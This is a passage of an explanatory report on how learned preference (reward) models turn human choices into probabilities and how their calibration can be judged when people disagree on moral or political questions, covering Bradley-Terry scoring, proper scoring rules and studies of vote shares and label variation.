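# Calibrating learned preference models on questions where human opinion is divided

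## How preference models turn human choices into probabilities

A preference model is a machine-learning model fitted to records of people choosing between two answers to the same question. Given a question and an answer, it returns a numerical score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first to the second. AI companies use preference models, also called reward models, to train the language models behind chatbots and to grade what those chatbots write.

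A preference model's forecast is often easy to interpret because nearly everyone who reads the two answers picks the same one. On a moral or political question, people may split 60 to 40 even after reading both answers carefully. The model still gives a probability, but whether it is meaningful depends on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

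### Comparing two answers

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train software to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using goals that were hard to write down as a formula, such as doing a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, which removed the pair from the data. The researchers fitted a model to these choices and trained the software to earn high scores from it. An experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

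For language models, raters compare written answers instead of clips, and they commonly mark their choice on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Most teams then keep only which answer won. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They also included no ties and left out every comparison in which the rater had expressed only the weakest degree of preference, which removed some close calls before training started.

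### From scores to probabilities

A preference model for text is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number at the end of the answer. Call the scores of two answers $r_A$ and $r_B$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, turns them into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.405 and B scores 1.000. The gap is 0.405, $e^{-0.405}$ is about 0.667, and $1/(1 + 0.667)$ is about 0.60, so the model predicts that A wins 60 percent of the time. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 0.847 gives 70 percent, and a gap of 2.197 gives 90 percent.

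The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both scores leaves it unchanged, so a score of 1.405 for answer A doesn't by itself show how many people like that answer. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A score difference of 0.405 equals about 70 Elo points.

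Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison, the training program uses the formula to compute the probability of the answer the rater chose, then assigns a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.105 if that probability is 90 percent and 2.303 if it is 10 percent. The program adjusts the model's parameters over many thousands of comparisons to reduce the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is the usual statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no event.

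Giving each answer a single score limits which combinations of forecasts the model can make. If it forecasts 60 percent for A over B and 60 percent for B over C, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, and the formula forces a forecast of 69 percent for A over C. But people might prefer A to B for its tone and B to C for its politics, and then divide evenly between A and C. The Bradley-Terry model, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence*, "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". It is an approximation that often works well. Christiano and colleagues already found that they had to adjust it. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, they assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps every forecast between 5 and 95 percent.

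### How the scores steer training

Once the preference model is fitted, developers use it in place of the raters. The language model in training writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually reduce the score by a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. A simpler method is to generate several answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the parameters.

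This training loop does not use the probability directly. The Anthropic researchers used the raw score as the reward and conceded that there was "no good reason" to do so, apart from precedent. They also found that the scores were less well calibrated at the high end, and training pushes the model toward high-scoring responses.

Instead of using a separate scoring model, some developers prompt a language model to choose the better of two answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Both approaches raise the same questions about probability, so this report uses "grader" for any learned model that judges answers.

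### Hard and soft labels

Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and seven choose A. The developer must turn these ten choices into a training target. A hard label is either 0 or 1, and if the developer goes by the majority, it is 1 here, meaning that A won. A soft label can fall in between, and here it is 0.7, the share of people who chose A. The hard label discards the three votes for B, so the model is trained on a 7 to 3 split as if all ten people had agreed.

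Christiano and colleagues used soft labels before they became as popular as they are now. When a contractor in their experiments called two clips equal, each clip received a soft label of 0.5. That label records one person's indifference, whereas the 0.7 above records a disagreement among ten people, each of whom may have been quite sure.

Target probabilities come from either human votes or another model's predictions. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes the first method for pictures that annotators label differently, where the share of votes for each label becomes its target probability. Using another model's probabilities is cheaper and needs no raters.

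Counting the votes of ten people gives only a rough estimate of the vote share, the fraction of a stated population that prefers A to B. If the population were split exactly in half, a random panel of ten would still produce seven or more votes for A about one time in six.

### Calibration

Weather forecasting supplies the standard example. Take all the days on which a forecaster announced a 70 percent chance of rain. If it rained on roughly 70 percent of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If it rained on only half, the forecasts were overconfident. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the condition as

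$$P(y = 1 \mid f(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $f(x)$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Calibration belongs to a collection of forecasts. One wet Tuesday can neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 70 percent.

The Anthropic researchers ran this check on their preference models. They grouped held-out comparisons by score gap, measured how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring answer, and compared these rates with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring answer somewhat more often than the score gap implied.

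The usual way to plot such a check is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts into bins and shows each bin as a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose a grader makes 100 forecasts about which of two answers, A or B, a rater will choose. In 60 cases it gives A a probability of 0.6, and raters choose A in 33 of them, or 55 percent. In the other 40 it gives A a probability of 0.9, and raters choose A in 30, or 75 percent. Both points fall below the diagonal, so the grader is overconfident, and more so at 0.9 than at 0.6.

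Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use it as their main measure: take the gap between forecast and frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. In the example that is

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.55 - 0.60| + 0.4 \times |0.75 - 0.90| = 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09.$$

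ECE is popular but somewhat fragile, because it depends on the choice of bins. In Pavlovic's worked example, the same nine predictions have an ECE of 0.104 with five bins and 0.176 with ten. A worse defect is that a forecaster can reach a perfect ECE with almost no information. If raters choose the first answer in 60 percent of all pairs, a grader that gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 in every pair, regardless of content, has an ECE of zero.

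### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Catching the lazy grader requires a measure that scores each forecast separately. Two common measures are the Brier score, $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability that the rater picks A and $y$ is 1 if the rater does and 0 otherwise, and the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, though some authors flip the sign and maximise. If a grader forecasts 0.6 for A and the rater picks A, the Brier score is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the log score is 0.511. If the rater picks B, they are 0.36 and 0.916. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

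Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many reasonable-looking measures are not proper, including the absolute loss, $|y - q|$, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists beside the other two.

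The pair with the 7 to 3 split shows the difference. Suppose that 70 percent of the whole population really prefers A, and score each forecast against the choice of one person drawn at random. The expected results are these:

| Forecast for A | Brier score | Log score | Absolute loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 0.7 (true share) | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 70% |
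| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 | 70% |

When 70 percent of people prefer one answer, the expected Brier and log scores are best at a prediction of 0.7. Expected absolute loss is lowest at a prediction of 1.0, so a forecaster scored on it does best by treating the 70 percent majority as a certainty.

Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the grader's favourite is also the rater's choice, is the same for every forecast above one half, because each names A as the favourite and 70 percent of people choose A. Roitman says for this reason that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. By Gneiting and Raftery's definitions, it is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest forecast ties with the others. A team that picks its grader by accuracy alone therefore has no reason to prefer one that reports 0.7 over one that reports 0.99, even though the two differ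 only in that number on divided questions.

A grader can get worse proper scores on moral questions than on factual ones without being any worse calibrated, because the best attainable score depends on how divided people are. Even the perfect forecast in the table has a Brier score of 0.21. The best attainable Brier score is 0.24 on a 60 to 40 split and zero on a unanimous question.

Developers fit a preference model by minimising the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. In expectation, only the true probabilities minimise this score, which is the main reason to hope that preference models come out calibrated. There is less reason to hope for this when a large network is trained on a limited set of examples. Guo and colleagues found that an image classifier's error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 percent during a stretch of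 training in which its log score on those images got worse, as the classifier became overconfident.

### Forecasts without a right answer

Every measure so far needs a $y$, an event that came out one way or the other. Rain and questions with known answers both provide one. Pavlovic points out that the standard calibration measures assume such a ground-truth label, although annotators can disagree for good reasons and may never resolve their disagreement. Preference data contain many such cases, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that "two reasonable annotators may disagree". Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Lambert adds that the answer raters chose is often just better than the alternative they saw, not correct.

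Suppose that 60 percent of adults in some country prefer answer A to answer B on whether a doctor may help a dying patient end her life, and that a grader gives A a probability of 0.6. No later event will show whether A was right. We could treat a random adult's choice as the outcome, but another adult might choose differently. If we used the majority's choice instead, a forecast that matched the country exactly would look underconfident. The 60 percent forecast may be as good as a forecast can get, even though there may be no correct outcome to check it against.

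## What a preference probability of 60 percent can mean

In the example of the dying patient, 60 percent was the share of a country's adults who preferred answer A. A grader's output of 0.6 comes without such a definition, so a reader can interpret it in at least five ways, each of which requires different evidence. It can be right under one interpretation and badly wrong under another.

### Five readings

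Perhaps the most natural reading is that answer A has a 60 percent chance of being objectively better. This is easy to check on questions with known answers, by collecting a few hundred pairs in which the grader gave one answer 0.6 and counting how often that answer was correct. A result near 45 percent would show that the reading is false for this grader. Moral questions can't be checked this way because they have no answer key that both sides accept, though one answer may still be better than the other.

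The number can also stand for a vote share. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, define calibration this way for programs that sort texts into classes:

$$P(Y = c \mid X = x) = f_c(x) \quad \text{for every class } c,$$

where $x$ is the text, $Y$ is the class that a randomly chosen person gives it, and $f_c(x)$ is the program's probability for class $c$. With two answers, the classes are "prefers A" and "prefers B". A poll can refute such a forecast for a single pair. If only 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen adults prefer A, then 0.6 is almost certainly wrong. A rain forecast for a single day allows no such test, whereas a thousand people can judge the same two answers.

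When a grader is fitted to votes, a probability of 0.6 estimates the share of people who prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. If every adult slightly preferred A, the vote share would be 100 percent and the grader would give A a probability near 1. Some readers will still take 0.6 to mean that a typical person mildly prefers A, and 0.95 that she strongly prefers it, because the Bradley-Terry model computes the probability from a gap between scores, and a score looks like an amount of quality. Measuring strength requires asking people how much better A is, for instance by asking what they would pay for it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) reports 25,000 newly collected judgments of this kind. It also proves that no algorithm using only choices between responses can reliably find the language model that people like best, since such choices don't show whether correcting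 a factual error on one prompt matters more than improving the style on another.

A probability of 0.6 can also describe one person, who would choose A on six occasions out of ten. Asking her the same question repeatedly would test that. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed 404 people pairs of fictional patients who needed the same kidney, over three to five sessions, and repeated six of the pairs throughout. On average, people made their usual choice 80 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the pair, so a figure of 0.6 would be wrong for the typical participant. The frequency also needs a time period, because the way a person chooses can change. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these participants had grown tired or made up their minds.

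Finally, 0.6 may reflect only the grader's lack of knowledge. If so, more evidence should change it, such as further training comparisons of the same type or facts about the people who will choose. If the forecast stays at 0.6 as relevant evidence accumulates, and a large poll then finds 60 percent, ignorance is a poor explanation. We shouldn't assume that a model's uncertainty matches division among people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, compared the probabilities of BERT, an early language model, with the ratings of dozens of people on whether one sentence followed from another. BERT's uncertainty depended mostly on which dataset a sentence pair came from. It spread its probability over several labels for nearly every pair in one dataset and put almost all of it on a single label in another. Neither pattern tracked where people disagreed.

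### Four hard cases

The readings diverge on particular pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks whether New York or Rome is further north. Answer A says New York, answer B correctly says Rome, and 60 percent of people prefer A. Three other pairs for comparison are two one-sided answers on whether abortion should be legal, two near-identical paraphrases of one answer, and two recommendations about which of two patients should get a kidney, in a case where everyone is torn. The entries below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

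| Pair | Is A objectively better? | Vote share for A | Typical strength of preference | One person asked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York or Rome | No | 60% | Weak | Usually the same answer |
| Abortion, one answer per side | No agreed check | 60% | Strong | Nearly always the same answer |
| Near-identical paraphrases | Neither is better | 50% | None | A about half the time |
| Kidney dilemma | No agreed check | 50% | Torn, with high stakes | A about half the time |

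Suppose 60 percent of people prefer "New York" as the answer to a geography question, and it is wrong. A grader that gives the answer 0.6 has predicted their preferences correctly, but anyone who wants a truthful chatbot should not reward that answer. On abortion, 0.6 is the correct share of people who favor one side, but it doesn't show which side is right or how much either side cares.

For the paraphrases, 0.5 is the best forecast even for a grader with perfect knowledge, so a probability near one half does not prove that the grader lacks knowledge. The kidney dilemma has the same vote share, but its respondents may care a great deal about the outcome. The table has no column for the grader's lack of knowledge because it could produce 0.5 in any of the four rows, including the one about cities.

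### Two confident camps or one undecided public

*What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône* to illustrate the problem. In one imagined population, half the viewers find the painting peaceful and feel content, and the rest grow homesick and feel sad. In another, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. A 50 percent forecast of contentment is calibrated in both populations.

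A little algebra shows why more votes don't help. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ chooses A when asked. The vote share is the average of all the $p_i$. With two equal camps, half the people have $p_i = 1$ and half have $p_i = 0$. With an undecided public, everyone has $p_i = 0.5$. Both averages are 0.5. If we draw $n$ people at random and take one vote from each, the chance of getting exactly $k$ votes for A is

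$$\binom{n}{k} \, 0.5^n$$

in both populations. Ten million votes, one per person, would leave us exactly where ten did. The same goes for a grader trained on those votes. As Li and colleagues point out, the usual training methods score a forecast against one person's choice at a time, so the average score depends only on how often people choose each answer. They propose a method that also estimates which beliefs lie behind the choices.

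A second answer from the same person separates the two populations. The chance that her two answers match is $p_i^2 + (1 - p_i)^2$, which is 1 for a member of a confident camp and 0.5 for someone who is completely torn.

In the larger study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 52 people chose between fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and certain pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers measured each person's stability on a pair, the percentage of times they made their more frequent choice. People choosing at random would average about 60 percent. Participants averaged 86.4 percent on a pair that split the answers 52.9 to 47.1, and 85.8 percent on another that split them 63 to 37.

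From the average and spread of the stability scores, we can estimate that two answers by the same person on the evenly split pair would match about 80 percent of the time. This is closer to the 100 percent we would see if everyone had a fixed preference than to the 50 percent we would see if everyone answered at random. Most participants leaned one way, though some leaned only slightly.

Surveys can also let people say they are undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups the same 15 dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. The first group, of 60 people, had to pick a patient. They cast 751 votes for the more popular patients and 149 for the others, a split of 83 to 17. The second group, of 62 people, could also choose to let a coin decide. They cast 581 votes for the more popular patients, 74 for the others and 275 for the coin.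 About 30 percent of the second group's answers were therefore undecided, and the first group's votes did not show this indecision.

The more popular patients got 83 percent of the votes in the forced group. In the other group, dropping the coin votes gives them 89 percent, and counting each coin vote as half a vote for each patient gives them 77 percent. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both as matches for the forced group's figure. If the two groups were alike, the undecided would have had to lean about 71 to 29 towards the more popular patient, so many of them apparently had a leaning that they did not want to act on.

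People can be undecided because the options seem equal, because both seem good or both seem bad, or because each is better in some respect. An extreme case is *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. A coin-flip option does not distinguish between these reasons for indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives language models similar dilemmas with more specific options, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Offering such options to human respondents could help separate near-identical paraphrases from dilemmas that leave everyone torn.

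When raters must pick one answer, their votes don't show who was undecided or who would have accepted either answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. Suppose 40 percent of people accept only answer A, 20 percent accept only B, and 40 percent accept both and pick at random when forced to choose. The vote is 60 to 40. It would be the same if 60 percent accepted only A and 40 percent accepted only B. Showing everyone A would give an unacceptable answer to 20 percent of the first population and 40 percent of the second.

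If a preference probability of 60 percent reflects a split between camps, it helps the developer to find out which camp a user is in. If it reflects that everyone is torn, knowing who the user is won't help much, though more information about the case might.

### Division over an issue and division over answers

A vote share for two answers shows which answer people prefer, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of their opinion on the issue. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the state should execute murderers. Answer A sets out the main arguments on both sides, and answer B is a rant in favour of one. People who split evenly on capital punishment might still choose A by nine to one. A grader that gives A a probability of 0.9 would then be calibrated, but this wouldn't show that 90 percent of people share some view about executions.

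Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, found agreement of this sort on 20 divided US issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Each of 7,434 people gave their own position on four of the issues and rated one AI answer on each. For abortion, people were divided into sides by whether they thought it should be legal. On every issue, at least one answer received high approval from both sides. The answers that did so most reliably gave a short paragraph from each side's perspective and closed with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average.

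These were ratings of single answers, though, and they can't safely be used to predict choices between two answers, which is what a grader forecasts. Stray and colleagues also found that people approved somewhat more of a one-sided answer that took their own side, by less than 10 percent on average. If a balanced answer were paired with one that argues for legal abortion, supporters of legal abortion might narrowly choose the one-sided answer, while opponents chose the balanced one by a wide margin. The votes would then split along the lines of the issue, even though both sides approve of the balanced answer. If the one-sided answer were replaced with something incoherent, nearly everyone would choose the balanced answer, even though public opinion on abortion had not changed.

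To find questions that divide people over answers, then, it isn't enough to pick controversial topics. Someone has to show people the actual pair.

### Is disagreement signal or noise?

So far I have treated a split vote as a fact about people that a grader ought to get right.

 Many machine-learning projects have treated it as a defect instead, taking the majority's label as the truth and the other votes as mistakes. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attacked this practice with the slogan that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Put together with later work, the argument runs as follows:

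1. If people disagree only because they make mistakes, their ratings should scatter around a single value.
2. On some items, careful people's ratings gather around two values, and new ratings fall into the same two groups.
3. More context and stricter instructions do not turn the two groups into one, except by forcing people's hands.
4. A single label cannot represent two groups.
5. For these items, the training data should therefore keep the split.

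The best evidence for two groups comes from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. They showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to mark how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Even with one rating per person, a slider can distinguish confident groups that disagree, whose ratings cluster at different points, from undecided people, whose ratings cluster in the middle. The researchers removed raters whose answers bore little relation to anyone else's. For each pair, they then fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to most of the ratings, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. About 20 percent of the pairs had a substantial second group. Most of the others showed consensus around one value, which supports the older practice for the majority of items.

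The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the rise. But fatigue should spread ratings out without sorting them into groups, and the evidence for separate groups was stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

Aroyo and Welty found that detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as placing her in the capital, although she is clearly somewhere else.

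Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, extends the case to data, training and evaluation across language processing. She uses "human label variation" only for plausible differences between people who are giving their best judgement, not for slips of attention. This restriction makes the argument easier to defend, but applying it requires separating errors from real variation, which Plank lists as an open challenge.

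One objection is that much disagreement comes from carelessness or confusion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts inattention, unclear guidelines and administrators' errors as noise, and uses "signal" only for disagreement that arises when people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Aroyo and Welty themselves acknowledge that disagreement can mean a worker "is not doing a good job".

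Carelessness alone probably can't make a unanimous preference look like a 60 to 40 split. If a fraction $e$ of people choose at random and the rest all prefer A, the vote share for A is $1 - e/2$. With 10 percent answering at random, a unanimous preference looks like 95 to 5. To look like 60 to 40, it would need 80 percent of people to answer at random, and ordinary attention checks would catch that. The kidney studies also suggest that inconsistent answers come more from difficulty than from haste. On the pair that split almost evenly, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. People also changed their answers more often when the two patients' claims were close by their own standards.

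Unclear instructions are a more serious problem, because they can produce two groups that look exactly like moral camps. Suppose half the raters take "better" to mean "more accurate" and the rest take it to mean "closer to my own view". Both groups may be careful and confident, and a new sample of raters would split in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test would find two groups here but could not show that a clearer question would merge them. The only remedy is to reword the question and see whether the split remains.

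Difficult wording also contributes to disagreement. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied three datasets in which people labelled the morals or values expressed in short texts. Features of the texts, above all their complexity, explained about 3, 10 and 18 percent of the variation in disagreement. The rest can't simply be attributed to differing values, because the datasets had no information about the annotators.

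Researchers have moved a long way towards Aroyo and Welty's view. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), reviewing work from 2020 to 2025, call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. This goes too far as a general rule, given how many of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's items showed consensus. The argument is strong where people still disagree after researchers have removed careless answers and made the question clear. Many moral and political questions probably meet this condition, but researchers have to check each one.

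### Naming the population, the question and the outcome

One usable version of the 60 percent forecast is that if we showed a randomly chosen Canadian adult these two answers to this prompt and required her to say which she would rather receive, she would choose A with probability 0.6. This forecast specifies a population, a question and an outcome, and changing any of them can change the correct probability.

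The vote share may differ between countries, and choosing whose votes should count is partly a moral decision. The share can also depend on the user's prompt and the instruction to raters. Stray and colleagues found significantly lower approval for answers to politically charged prompts than for answers to neutral prompts on the same issues. Asking which answer is more accurate may also give a different result from asking which one people would rather receive.

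The outcome is the easiest of the three to overlook. In the study by McElfresh and colleagues, the more popular patients received 83 percent of choices when people had to pick a patient, and 89 percent of definite choices when people could also opt for a coin flip. Both figures are valid, but a grader calibrated to one would be miscalibrated for the other. The Anthropic researchers also narrowed the outcome when they left out ties and the weakest preferences. Their calibration curves cover comparisons in which a crowdworker had a clear enough favourite, so a 60 percent forecast from such a model is little guide to how everyone else would have chosen.

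## What calibration means when no answer is agreed to be right

Once a forecast names its population, question and outcome, a researcher can check it by collecting votes. The standard practice is to treat the majority's choice on each item as the correct answer and compute ECE against it. Baan and colleagues showed that, under this procedure, even a forecaster that predicts the vote shares exactly can appear miscalibrated.

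### A perfect forecaster that fails the usual test

Their argument starts from a requirement. If a forecaster always states the exact share of people who choose each answer, a good definition of calibration should count her as calibrated. The usual test violates this requirement:

1. Imagine an oracle, a forecaster who knows every vote share and reports it.
2. The answer she rates highest is always the majority's choice, so her accuracy against the majority is 100 percent.
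3. Her confidence in that answer equals the majority's share, which is below 100 percent whenever people disagree.
4. Her ECE is therefore above zero, and she appears underconfident.

If 60, 70 and 80 percent of people prefer answer A on three pairs of answers, the oracle's average confidence is 70 percent and its accuracy is 100 percent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy on the three pairs are 40, 30 and 20 points, which gives an ECE of 30 points. A grader that always gave A a probability of 1 would have an ECE of zero, but it would misstate public opinion by the same amounts. Polling more people would not reduce the oracle's ECE, because the gap comes from real disagreement.

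The majority's choice is a legitimate event to forecast, but it is a different event from one person's choice. A pollster who is certain that 60 percent of voters favour a candidate should give that candidate nearly a 100 percent chance of winning. A preference model fitted to individual choices instead estimates the chance that one person picks A. The usual test compares that estimate with how often the majority picks A, so a mismatch is not evidence of a bad forecast.

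### The test on real votes

Baan and colleagues tried this on ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people judged each item. They read a context and a statement, then decided whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one item, an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. The votes were 35 for correct, 34 for incorrect and 31 for neither. Division is common in the collection because its creators chose items on which no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

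The classifier was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained further on this kind of task. The researchers tested it on about 1,500 items, before and after temperature scaling. This correction divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature, and then turns them into probabilities.

| Forecaster | Accuracy against the majority | ECE against the majority | Average distance from the vote shares |
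|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, temperature scaled | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle ranks last on ECE. The final column uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast probabilities and the vote shares. With two answers, this is the absolute difference between the forecast for A and the share who prefer A, so a forecast of 0.9 is 0.3 away from a 60 percent share.

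Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but little of the distance. The temperature was 2, which halves every score gap. With two answers, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.55. This improves forecasts that were far too extreme, but it worsens a forecast of 0.6 for A if 60 percent of people really do prefer A. The data showed both effects, with fewer very large errors after scaling but also fewer items with almost no error. The researchers picked the temperature on the test items themselves to see the most that the method could do, so the 0.03 is a best case.

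To judge how good a distance of 0.22 is, they built two human forecasters for comparison, each using the vote shares among 20 of the 100 annotators as its forecast for each item. The two had nearly the same spread of errors across items, with a total variation distance of 0.02 between them. RoBERTa's spread of errors was 0.50 away from theirs before scaling and 0.45 after. The comparison slightly favors the human forecasters, because their 20 votes were also among the 100 used as the reference, but that overlap can't explain a difference this large.

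### Three possible targets

The dispute is over what to use for $y$, the event that a calibration check needs. Here $v(x)$ is the share of people who prefer A on pair $x$, and $f(x)$ is the grader's forecast. A tester can use the majority label, which is 1 whenever $v(x)$ is above one half, use the vote of one randomly drawn person, which is 1 with probability $v(x)$, or compare $f(x)$ directly with $v(x)$ on each pair.

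Randomly drawn votes rescue the ordinary definition of calibration, which becomes

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(x) = p) = E[v(x) \mid f(x) = p] = p.$$

Among all the pairs that received a forecast of 0.6, the average vote share must be 60 percent. The oracle passes. So do some forecasters who know much less, because only the average has to be right. Comparing forecasts with vote shares pair by pair is stricter, and a grader that matches every share is automatically calibrated against random votes. Here are three forecasters on the pairs with shares of 60, 70 and 80 percent:

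| Forecasts for A | ECE, majority label | ECE, random votes | Average distance from vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 (oracle) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Correcting a model toward the wrong target can make it worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, generated artificial data in three clusters. In two of them everyone gives the same label, and in the middle one labels split 70 to 30 percent. They used majority labels both to train a small network and to fit its temperature. Fitting the temperature lowered expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but raised ECE against randomly drawn votes from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and dividing the network's logits by a number below 1 makes its forecasts more extreme.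 The majority label in the middle cluster is always the same, so moving the forecast past the correct 70 percent toward 100 improves the fit.

On ChaosNLI, the classifiers started out badly overconfident, and fitting a temperature to majority labels helped, but not enough. A large version of RoBERTa still had an ECE of 10.6 percent against random votes. Tao and colleagues reduced this to 3.2 percent by fitting the temperature to the full vote shares, and to 2.8 percent by fitting it to a single randomly chosen vote per item. One vote per item worked as well as a hundred here because the procedure estimates only one number from more than 1,500 items, and the expected log score is the same either way, apart from a constant that does not depend on the forecast. A team that cannot afford large panels can therefore still correct a grader's overall confidence, provided it keeps individual votes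 instead of replacing them with the majority's choice.

A low ECE on random votes again overstated the progress on individual items. Moving from majority labels to vote shares cut ECE by more than two thirds but improved the average log score against the full shares only from 0.886 to 0.862. A single temperature softens or sharpens every forecast together, so with two answers it can't change which pairs the grader rates as more divided. Corrections with more parameters can do better. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe annotators find instances of cyberbullying, fitted a 12-parameter correction to the annotators' label distributions. The corrected model scored 0.233, 0.144 and 0.764 on three measures of distance from those distributions, and also training the model on the distributions improved these only to 0.228, 0.137 and 0.755. Baan and colleagues' result is therefore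 evidence against one crude correction aimed at the majority, but it isn't a reason to avoid correcting models after training.

Vote shares sometimes serve the opposite role, as forecasts of a correct answer. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives an example with 40 four-option questions and 100 annotators for each. If option 1 gets 60 percent of the votes on one group of questions and 80 percent on the rest, the crowd is calibrated if option 1 is correct on 60 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. This check needs an answer key, which a question about assisted dying lacks.

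### The grader that always answers 0.5

The middle row of the table above shows the lazy grader, and random votes don't detect it either. In many tests, such a grader needs no information at all. If the tester shuffles which answer is called A, A wins half of all votes on average, whatever the questions are, so a grader that always outputs 0.5 will pass.

Forecasts can also be calibrated without any understanding of the subject. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) recall a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra, which showed that a forecasting procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run "no matter what the outcomes turn out to be". The procedure works by tracking how earlier forecasts turned out.

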